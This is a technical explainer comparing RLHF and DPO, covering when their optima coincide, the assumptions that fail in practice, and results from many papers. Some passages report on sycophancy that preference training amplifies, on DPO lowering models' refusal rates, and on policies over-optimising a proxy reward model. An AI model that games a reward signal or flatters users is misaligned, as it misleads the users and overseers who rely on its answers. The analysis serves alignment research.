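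Because the proof assumes unlimited data, it can treat the observed share of choices as the true probability. With few comparisons, there may be no best fit. If A happens to win every time, raising A's reward always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. According to a 1957 result that Fang and colleagues describe, a finite best fit exists only if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group has a member that beat some member of the other.

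### A disputed extra assumption

Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence depends on another implicit condition, that the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Otherwise, they say, the two methods optimise different objectives.

This condition fails if the rewards stay the same but the reference probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The RLHF optimum is then about 0.26 for A and 0.67 for B, so the model usually gives B although people prefer A. With unlimited comparisons, DPO still has the same optimum as RLHF. The difference in implicit reward between A and B that minimizes DPO's loss is still 1, so the ratio of A's probability to B's is (0.1 / 0.7) · e, or about 0.39, as in RLHF.

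In an appendix to their paper, they acknowledge that the substitution behind DPO is valid in such cases too. The claimed divergence comes from treating each pair as if labellers always chose the same response. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, so it has no minimum. This is a real problem with small datasets, but it would pull DPO away from the RLHF optimum whether or not the extra condition held. The condition does identify a real weakness, but both methods share it.

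### Agreeing with each other and being right

The proof contains two claims that need different assumptions, though readers often treat them as one. The first is that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum when trained on the same comparisons. The second is that this optimum is the right one for the reward people actually have in mind.

| Assumption | Needed for the two methods to agree? | Needed for the shared optimum to be right? |
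|---|---|---|
| The reference policy gives every response some probability | Yes | Yes |
| Exact optimization | Yes | Yes |
| Realizability | No, if the reward models and policies match | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry preferences | No, if both methods fit that model | Yes |
| Comparisons that connect all responses | No, though several policies may tie for best | Yes |
| Unlimited data | No | Yes |

In the version by Swamy and colleagues, DPO and RLHF agree for any number of comparisons and any coverage, given realizability. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops realizability and instead assumes that the available reward models are the implicit rewards of the available policies, up to a constant for each prompt. The best-fitting reward model is then the implicit reward of some available policy, and that policy is also optimal for it.

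So the two methods can agree and both be wrong. Suppose labellers choose A over B in only 60 of 100 comparisons, through bad luck, and B over C in 60 of 100. Both methods then give A a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.78. Or suppose people's preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 70% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce those preferences. If labellers compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, and both methods leave the reference policy unchanged.

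### The shared optimum includes its flaws

When the assumptions hold, anything that depends only on the optimum carries over, including whatever the labellers got wrong.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula for π* to calculate how preference training changes the rate of any behaviour, such as sycophancy. The change is the covariance, under the reference policy, between the behaviour and e^(r/β), divided by Z. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if it is over-represented among the responses with the highest rewards.

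Suppose A agrees with a user's false belief while B and C do not, and A has the highest reward because the labellers like agreement. The reference policy agrees half the time. The average e^r is 2.718 for responses that agree and 0.747 for those that don't. Multiplying the difference by 0.5 × 0.5 and dividing by Z gives an increase of 0.284, which raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 78.4%. The calculation is the same whether the developer used RLHF or DPO.

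Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes if the reference policy is already confident, because the product of the two probabilities is then close to zero. This is true of the absolute change, but the relative change can still be large. If the reference policy agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise the rate to about 3.5%, more than tripling it.

The remedy for sycophancy also transfers from RLHF to DPO. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original rate. In the example, the penalty lowers A's reward by 1.29, and the optimum becomes 0.5, 0.40 and 0.10. RLHF can subtract the penalty from the reward model's score. DPO has no separate score, but adding the penalty to the implicit reward of each agreeing response inside the loss gives the same optimum.

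RLHF and DPO share another flaw, which appears when users want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Kunhe Yang, 2025) measures it as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any policy could give users to the average satisfaction the trained policy gives them. Even without a KL penalty, this ratio is at least about twice as large for RLHF and DPO as for Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a method that doesn't assume a single reward. With the penalty, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on which pairs people compare. Switching from RLHF to DPO doesn't fix this, because both methods fit one reward function to everyone's preferences.

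### Properties outside the proof

The proof compares the solutions of DPO and RLHF but doesn't cover how training reaches them. DPO takes larger steps on comparisons that its implicit reward ranks wrongly. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert notes that the dataset and β determine how far DPO ends up from the reference policy, while some reinforcement learning runs adjust the penalty on that distance during training.

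Stopping short of the endpoint can make a large difference. In one of their original experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small model, to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. No policy can beat the optimum at a given divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of it.

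The proof also doesn't cover sample efficiency, the number of comparisons a method needs. Shi and colleagues explain why DPO may need more. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy has to assign a probability to the first token before the rest exists. Suppose responses A and B both begin with "Yes" and response C begins with "No". To give "Yes" the right probability, the policy has to combine the rewards of A and B with how likely the reference policy was to continue to each, so the policy's target can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

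They prove a gap for a task with two-token responses and a reward that depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks in proportion to (k log d) / n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. However, the faster rate applies to an estimator that is hard to compute, and the bound for the practical alternative is too weak to prove a gap. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset, a separate reward model also did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

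The proof also doesn't cover the model's internal mechanism, so two models that both reach π* may still react differently to further fine-tuning.

The largest gap is behaviour on unseen prompts. The derivation solves each prompt separately, so comparisons on one prompt don't constrain the policy on another. A real network does generalise between prompts, but how it does so depends on its architecture and training. Even the broader theorem by Swamy and colleagues shows only that the two methods have the same set of best policies. With limited data, that set can include policies that fit the comparisons equally well but behave differently on a new prompt, and RLHF and DPO may produce different ones. Rafailov and colleagues themselves listed generalisation to new kinds of prompt as an open question.

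## Which assumptions of the DPO-RLHF proof fail in practice?

Real training breaks every assumption of the proof to some degree. Labellers compare only a few of the possible responses to a prompt, they often judge each pair just once, and no network can represent every policy. Some of these failures make DPO and RLHF produce different policies, so a property of one may not hold for the other, while others lead both methods to the same wrong policy.

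### Responses that nobody compared

In the derivation's three-response example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with β = 1. If labellers compare only A with B, the RLHF optimum, (0.784, 0.173, 0.042), has the same DPO loss as (0.078, 0.017, 0.904), a policy that gives C, the worst response, about 90% of the time. This is because the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, which is the same in both policies.

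With the true rewards, the first policy scores 0.55 on the RLHF objective and the second scores about −2.0. The first is 0.19 nats from the reference policy, and the second is 1.17 nats away.

RLHF has no labels showing that C is bad either, so C's score is whatever the reward model happens to produce. But in its second stage, RLHF draws responses from the policy it is training. If the policy starts to give C too often, C appears in the samples and the KL penalty pushes its share back down. DPO lacks this check because it computes log ratios only for responses in the dataset, which doesn't include C. For RLHF to give C 90% of the time, the reward model would have to score C at about 4.4 while scoring A at 1. If A and B keep their scores of 1 and 0 and the developer caps all scores at 1, C's share can't rise above 25%, from a starting share of 20%.

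*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme version in which the reference policy never produces the third response. DPO can minimise its loss with the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9). Any probability on the third response makes PPO's KL penalty infinite, so PPO converges to (1, 0, 0) instead.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that this example needs labellers who always make the same choice, and that it lets DPO's implicit reward be wrong by any amount. Their own example is harder to dismiss because it assumes the implicit reward is nearly right on the responses that the reference policy produces, with a mean squared error of only 0.01. The reward could still be 0.1 too low on every one of those responses. With β = 1, that multiplies each response's probability by e^(−0.1), so the probabilities add up to 90.5%. The other 9.5% goes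 to a response that the reference policy never produces, which makes the KL divergence infinite again.

A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the divergence stays finite. For this case, Song and colleagues define a coverage factor, the largest ratio between a response's probability under any available policy and its probability under the reference model. DPO falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to this factor times the square root of the reward error. But a long response may have a reference probability of e^(−100), which allows a factor of up to e^100 and makes the bound too large to be useful.

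For RLHF, the coverage factor only has to cover policies near the reference policy. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the RLHF optimum has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β nats from the reference policy. The resulting bound is never worse than DPO's and can be much better, but it can still be poor. For example, R = 1 and β = 0.1 allow 20 nats, and Song and colleagues point out that even a modest KL divergence permits an enormous probability ratio on a single response. Their theorems prove that RLHF needs less coverage than DPO, but not that real datasets provide enough for RLHF.

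The same researchers tested the explanation with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty on responses drawn from the current policy and needs no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the KL divergence from the reference policy from 69 nats to 49, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. Published PPO results on this task were still higher. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09.

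The example with C exaggerates DPO's freedom in one respect, because responses in a real network share weights, so training on some of them also changes the probabilities of the others. Suppose a policy has a single adjustable weight θ and gives the responses L, M and R probabilities in proportion to e^θ, 1 and e^(−θ). It starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. If labellers compare only M with R, and prefer M by a reward gap of 1, DPO moves θ to 1. L rises to 67%, while M falls to 24% and R to 9%.

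Song and colleagues use a similar example to explain how DPO can find the best response even when it is missing from the data. M lost probability although people preferred it (likelihood displacement), which was good if L was the best answer. But training would have raised L's probability just the same if L was a harmful answer that nobody thought to include.

### Labelling the policy's own responses

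Online DPO addresses coverage more directly by drawing both responses in each pair from a policy close to the current one and getting a new label for them. A policy that gave C 90% of the time would compare C with A or B in about 17% of its pairs, and training on those labels would quickly lower C's probability. But a person or, more often, a reward model must supply labels throughout training, which removes much of DPO's simplicity.

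Shi and colleagues prove that, with the right mixture of sampling policies, the gradient of online DPO comes close to the gradient of the RLHF objective. The approximation gets worse as rewards grow or when the implicit reward fits them badly. In their tests on GPT-2-large with reward scales of 0.4, 1 and 4, online DPO fell further behind RLHF as the scale increased. So online sampling brings the two methods closer during training as well as at the optimum, but only when the rewards are moderate and the policy can fit them.

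### Labels that look certain

A reward gap of 1 means people choose A over B 73% of the time. At 99.9% the gap is 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite.

The KL penalty cannot hold the policy near the reference when the reward gap between two responses is infinite. With β = 10, a strong penalty, the best ratio of A to B is 1.84 if A wins 73% of comparisons and 3.3 if A wins 99.9%. If A always wins, the gap is infinite, and so is the best ratio, whatever the value of β. Azar, Guo and colleagues made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024).

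This can happen even when annotators would disagree about a pair. If a dataset has one label per pair, the winner of each pair has won 100% of the time, even if a larger panel would have split 73 to 27. A network that can't memorise individual pairs will average over similar ones and recover something like the true split, but long training on a small dataset makes memorising easier.

The reward model in RLHF has the same problem in theory, because its best-fitting scores are also infinite, but in practice developers rarely let it fit perfectly. Suppose they add a penalty of 0.05 times the squared reward gap to its loss. Even if A wins every comparison, the best gap is 1.63, which predicts that people choose A 84% of the time. The KL penalty then affects the policy again, and the optimal ratio of A to B is 8.5 at β = 1 and 1.96 at β = 10. Azar and colleagues regard such underfitting as a hidden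 advantage of RLHF. Clipping or normalising the scores, which Song and colleagues describe as standard practice, also keeps them finite.

So this difference between the methods comes from how people train reward models, not from the mathematics that links the two objectives, and a developer can add a similar limit to DPO. Azar and colleagues' method, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets a finite target for the gap in implicit reward. In the version that Shi and colleagues give, the target is half the difference between the two preference probabilities, so it never exceeds 0.5. With β = 1 and labels that always favour A, the ratio of A to B stops at 2.75.

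However, IPO doesn't solve the coverage problem. Song and colleagues prove that it can also put probability on responses outside the reference policy's range. It also doesn't always produce better models than DPO. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with a baseline model's. After correction for length, IPO won 20.4% of comparisons and DPO won 25.1%.

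### Networks that cannot represent the answer

When a network can't represent the optimal policy, the policy that DPO picks depends on which pairs people compared. Gopalan and colleagues show that this dependence can lead to a bad policy, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

Their example also uses the one-weight policy over L, M and R, but the rewards are now 1 for L, 0 for M and 2 for R. If nearly all comparisons are between L and M, DPO mainly fits that pair and moves θ to about 1. The policy then gives L 67%, M 24% and R 9%, so the best response, R, loses most of its probability and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model and the same one-weight policy gives R 66%, M 25% and L 9%, for an average reward of 1.42.

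The data collector's choice of pairs determines the outcome. If most comparisons had been between L and R, DPO would have given R 51% and raised the average reward to 1.20. The outcomes can differ this way even when every label in both datasets is honest and the labellers have the same preferences.

Gopalan and colleagues conclude that good coverage isn't sufficient for DPO, since the reference policy in this example gives each response a probability of one third. Song and colleagues prove that good coverage is sufficient if the implicit reward is also accurate on responses drawn from the reference policy. Both results are right, because a policy with one weight can't meet that second condition here.

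As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds two extra variables for each comparison. These let the fitted reward differ from the implicit reward, but only in directions that don't affect the RLHF optimum for small changes to the policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The original model scored 25.4%, DPO 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%. DPO did worse than the original model in five of the ten subjects they list, including law and biology. The extra variables could also help by absorbing noisy labels, so the gain isn't conclusive evidence that misspecification caused DPO's lower score.

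Shi and colleagues work out what happens when the reward model, the policy or both are limited in what they can represent, still assuming unlimited data and exact optimization.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO reaches it, and RLHF may not |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO may not | Either can win, and they tie if the two model classes match |

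DPO and RLHF can have different optima when the policy can't represent every distribution over answers. Suppose L and R are good answers with a reward of 1 each, M is a harmful answer with a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The policy has a single weight, θ, and any change that makes L more likely relative to M makes R less likely relative to M by the same factor. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, these effects cancel, so the DPO loss is lowest when θ stays at 0 and the model still gives the harmful answer a third of the time. The RLHF optimum favours one of the good answers and gives the harmful one less than once in 10,000 tries.

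If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, M's score must lie halfway between the scores of L and R, while the policy can take any form. The best-fitting reward model then scores all three answers the same, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged and the harmful answer keeps its one-third probability. DPO avoids this error because it has no separate reward model. It finds the true optimum and gives the harmful answer about once in 44,000 tries.

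In a real pipeline, either the reward model or the policy could be too limited to represent the function it has to learn. Shi and colleagues expect the policy to have this problem first if the two models are the same size, because its function is more complicated. The reward model may be the more limited one when it is much smaller, as in an OpenAI project they mention that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

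Their small-scale experiments agree with the table. They used GPT-2-large and a safety dataset, treated an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward, and weakened the policy or the reward model by freezing some layers. RLHF did better than DPO with a weak policy and a perfect reward model, while DPO did better with a full policy and a weak reward model. DPO also did better when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

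They also attribute Rafailov and colleagues' original result on film reviews, where DPO beat PPO, to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also lost when it trained on the true reward.

Online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward model and the policy have matching limitations, because fresh samples can direct the fit towards responses that the policy gives. It doesn't help the one-weight policy with two good answers and a harmful one. Under the sampling scheme that Shi and colleagues analyse, the pulls from the two good answers still cancel at θ = 0.

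### Too few comparisons

Even when both models can represent the right answer, they have to learn it from limited data. Shi and colleagues show that when only k of d features affect the reward, a reward model's error shrinks like (k log d) / n, where n is the number of samples, while DPO's shrinks like d / n. DPO's error shrinks more slowly because its target mixes the reward with the reference policy's likely continuations. Even if only 10 of 1,000 features affect the reward, the policy may need all 1,000 weights, in which case the sparsity of the reward doesn't help it learn.

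The lower bound for DPO applies only once the number of comparisons, n, is at least on the order of d², which is about a million here. Developers also don't normally train reward models to find sparse solutions. The gap disappears if the policy is a simple function of features of the whole response, with no token-by-token structure. The result shows that DPO can be less efficient in principle, but it doesn't estimate how many fewer comparisons a real project would need with RLHF.

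Swamy and colleagues ask why RLHF should ever outperform DPO when the two model classes match and the optimum is the same. The reward model gets all its information from the comparisons, so the extra stage can lose information but can't add any.

Swamy and colleagues attribute RLHF's advantage over DPO to the fact that judging is often easier than writing. A fairly simple function may be enough to recognise a good summary, while the policy that writes good summaries is complicated. RLHF first finds a simple judge that fits the comparisons, then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple judge. DPO has to search all the policies its network can represent, with the same limited data. On this account, RLHF's advantage should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues' experiments support the explanation, and Shi and colleagues' two-token task is a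 worked example.

### A reference policy that favours the wrong answer

Yang and colleagues put the blame on the reference policy. Their disputed condition, that the RLHF optimum favours the preferred response in every pair, holds when

ln(π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)) > −(reward gap) / β

Their theorem states that RLHF and DPO optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for all pairs.

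Suppose a strongly biased reference policy gives the preferred answer 1% of the time and the rejected one 99%, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 1. The left side of the condition is −4.6 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. With unlimited labels that split 73 to 27, the DPO and RLHF optima still coincide, as they did in the milder example from the derivation. The ratio of the preferred answer to the rejected one is (0.01 / 0.99) · e, or 0.027, so both methods give the preferred answer only about 2.7% of the time.

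People choose the preferred answer almost three times out of four, so DPO and RLHF both fail here by making the rejected answer more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge RLHF's failure but argue that, in RLHF, developers can diagnose the problem and correct it by adjusting β. The same adjustment works for DPO. With β = 0.1, both optima give the preferred answer 99.6% of the time.

The theorem reaches a different conclusion only because its proof assumes one-sided labels. The proof starts from the RLHF optimum, raises the preferred answer's probability slightly, and shows that the DPO loss falls. This step never uses the failed condition, so the same argument would show that the two methods always differ. For example, the condition holds when the reference policy is evenly split, yet the loss on a one-sided label still falls from 0.31 to 0.13 as the gap in implicit reward grows from 1 to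 2. With one-sided labels, DPO moves towards the answer people prefer, while RLHF with a finite reward gap keeps that answer's probability at 2.7%.

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient is small when the reference policy is badly biased, which could leave training stuck. The gradient for a comparison includes the factor

σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w)

The claim is wrong at the start of training. Both implicit rewards are zero then, so the factor is exactly one half whether the reference policy gives the preferred answer 1% or 50% of the time.

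It has some force later in training. By the time the model gives the two answers equally often, the factor has dropped to 0.01 with β = 1, so further progress is slow. With β = 0.1 it is still 0.39. But training should also slow down as it nears the optimum. If the labels split 73 to 27 and β = 1, the pushes in the two directions balance when the model gives the preferred answer 2.7% of the time. DPO stops there because that is the optimum of both its objective and RLHF's.

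Yang and colleagues report that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20 in their data, which implies an average gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then choose the preferred response just 50.5% of the time, so these rewards are probably on the wrong scale. A gap of 1 would be more typical of a clear preference. If the log ratios follow a bell curve, a gap of that size would lower the failure rate to roughly 37%, which is still large.

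The comparison of probabilities may matter less than this figure suggests. The log ratios had a standard deviation of 47 nats, and differences in length could explain much of that. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, so a model can assign a long, good answer a lower probability than a short, bad one. It can still answer well most of the time, because its good answers can be spread across many wordings.

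Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), changes the DPO loss to

−ln σ(implicit reward of y_w − implicit reward of y_l − m), where m = γ · (1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l))

The margin m increases the gap that DPO targets, especially when the reference policy gives either response a low probability. In the 1% example, m is about 101γ, and a γ of 0.036 is just enough to raise the preferred answer to 50%. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough γ makes the optimum favour the preferred response in every pair in the dataset. For a response with a reference probability of e^(−100), however, the formula gives a margin far larger than a network could fit, so a practical version has to rescale it. CPO is also no longer equivalent to standard RLHF, because it approximates an objective with an added reward for ranking the training pairs correctly. A stricter variant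 sets a minimum margin for each pair, but Yang and colleagues have not yet tested it in experiments.

On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, slightly above DPO's 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The gap was much larger when the researchers deliberately made the reference policy worse by training it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was then 15% to 17%, while CPO's was 24% to 28%. This is good evidence that DPO depends on a decent reference policy and that a margin can compensate for a poor one. The experiment compared DPO only with CPO, so it doesn't show a difference between DPO and RLHF. An RLHF run from the same degraded model, with the same β, would start with the same disadvantage.

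## Do RLHF and DPO fail in the same ways?

RLHF and DPO share some failures but not all. Both can make a model worse by moving it too far from the reference policy. DPO can also lower the probability of the preferred responses it trains on, so much that a model trained only to refuse harmful requests refuses fewer of them. Experiments on mathematics and tool use found that reinforcement learning can have a related problem, but they didn't cover refusals. Few studies compare the two methods directly on safety, and their results don't consistently favour either.

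### How training on refusals can reduce them

As the DPO loss falls, the preferred and rejected responses can both lose probability. This likelihood displacement is sometimes harmless, but *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls it catastrophic when the lost probability goes to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement and call for a one-token answer. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those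 of "No" and "Never". Training the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes".

The cause is how a model scores tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector and the model's final activation vector. Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the activation vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

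Suppose these vectors are (3, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−3, 2) for "Yes", where the first number represents negation. "No" minus "Never" is (0, 2), so the negation they share cancels out. Moving the activations by (0, 2) raises the score of "No" by 2 and of "Yes" by 4, and lowers the score of "Never" by 2. If the model starts at 95% "No", 4% "Yes" and 1% "Never", one move leaves it at 76% "No" and 24% "Yes", and a second leaves it at 30% "No" and 70% "Yes". The DPO loss falls with each move because "Never" becomes less likely relative to "No".

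Training also changes the token vectors, and longer responses involve many activation vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that similarity between the two responses still drives displacement, and they derive a score to measure it:

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊

S₊ is the sum of the final activation vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, S₋ is the same sum for the rejected response, and the dot stands for the multiply-and-add operation above. To test the score, they used it to rank the comparisons in a general preference dataset, then trained models on groups of 512 comparisons with different scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

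They then tried to make two chat models safer. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, the model wrote two responses. A judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, on the training prompts. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

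For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such a pair gives the model no information about compliance, so it leaves a gap in coverage. Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the fall in refusal rates, as did keeping up to 15%. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of responses that people had labelled. So the failure comes from combining DPO's loss with pairs whose two responses are too alike, and developers can avoid it by choosing pairs whose responses clearly differ.

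Later work shows that the effect persists and depends on the starting model. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.99% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data lost more in the second. With a modified loss, only 10.91% did. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained on web text at the end of its basic training and the other on safety-related text. After SFT, the safety version refused slightly less often overall. The same DPO stage then reduced its refusals by less, so it ended up refusing more often than the web version.

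### Can reinforcement learning do the same?

Sampling in reinforcement learning should make displacement easier to correct. In the example, once the probability of "Yes" reaches 24%, the model samples it often. If the reward model scores "Yes" below "No", the update pushes the activations towards "No" minus "Yes", which is (6, −1). This mostly changes the first number, the negation component, which cancelled out under DPO. But a reward model trained only on "No" against "Never" has no label for "Yes", so the correction depends on how well the reward model generalises.

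Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that fresh samples don't remove the problem. They studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws several responses to each prompt, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, GRPO favours the group of correct responses over the group of incorrect ones, which resembles DPO.

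The researchers gave three small models mathematics questions, sampled eight answers to each, and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they started from the original weights, made one GRPO update and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. Many correct answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely, especially with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Most increased much more in probability when the researchers removed the penalty on wrong answers from the update. The worst cases tended to involve wrong answers that were nearly right, so penalising them also penalised steps that the correct answers needed.

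The penalties were still useful, because removing them altogether lowered average test accuracy by 1.3%. Reducing them only for the tokens most responsible for the problem worked better than standard GRPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports a more serious version of the problem in models that use tools, in which correct responses keep losing probability until training collapses.

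This is good evidence that DPO and reinforcement learning share the mechanism, since in both, making one response less likely also makes others that the model represents similarly less likely. It is much weaker evidence that RLHF would make a model comply with harmful requests. A mathematics checker scores every sampled answer correctly, and neither study used a learned reward model on refusals. If a reward model scored harmful answers low, the policy would be penalised for them as soon as it started to give them.

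### Two reward models from the same data

How well that correction works depends on the reward model. RLHF uses an explicit one, while the policy that DPO trains defines an implicit one. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The two kinds differed only in how they computed the reward. The explicit models used the activation vector for the whole response, and the implicit models used the probabilities of the individual tokens.

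Earlier studies had found that implicit models usually rank unseen responses less accurately. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to judge responses without learning to write good ones, so a need to learn both does not explain the lower accuracy. With β = 1, a policy can give every correct answer a reward 1 higher than every wrong answer while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. If the reference policy succeeds once in a trillion tries, the trained policy may still succeed less than three times in a trillion.

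They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, an implicit model based on Pythia-1B, a small open model, ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit model. The implicit model generated no valid route for any of the networks.

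Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF does better because judging is easier than writing. That may still explain why RLHF produces better policies, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't explain why implicit reward models rank responses less accurately.

Their explanation is that implicit models depend too much on the exact words. Suppose the preferred answer is "I agree" and a test answer is "That's right". An explicit model gives both answers similar activation vectors, so raising the reward of one usually raises the reward of the other. An implicit model raises the reward of "I agree" by making "I" a more likely first token. The probabilities of all first tokens sum to 1, so this can make "That" less likely and lower the reward of "That's right". Making a rejected answer less likely can raise the reward of its paraphrases in the same way.

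In a controlled test, researchers trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The differences were smaller, and did not always favour explicit models, in more realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

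| Training data | Test data | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

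Explicit reward models performed better on new wording, but implicit models trained on chat were almost 10 points more accurate than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Both kinds of model did little better than guessing on chat and code when they were trained on mathematics.

A safety team therefore can't assume that an RLHF reward model and a DPO policy have learned the same standard from the same comparisons. The wording problem could matter for refusals, which can be phrased in many ways, although these experiments did not test safety. Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to a DPO policy's behaviour. In the study of over-optimisation described next, it had little or no correlation with the quality of the policy's responses.

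### Over-optimisation affects both

*Over-optimisation* happens when a policy keeps improving on its training measure while its real quality falls. In RLHF, the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. The standard experiment is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Measuring real quality with people would have cost too much, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. Its choices supplied 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models, and they then trained policies against the smaller models with PPO. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true judge's score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed the formula

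true score = d · (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the score peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence reaches 20 nats, and is back to zero at 148 nats. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A KL penalty didn't give a better true score at any given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

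DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

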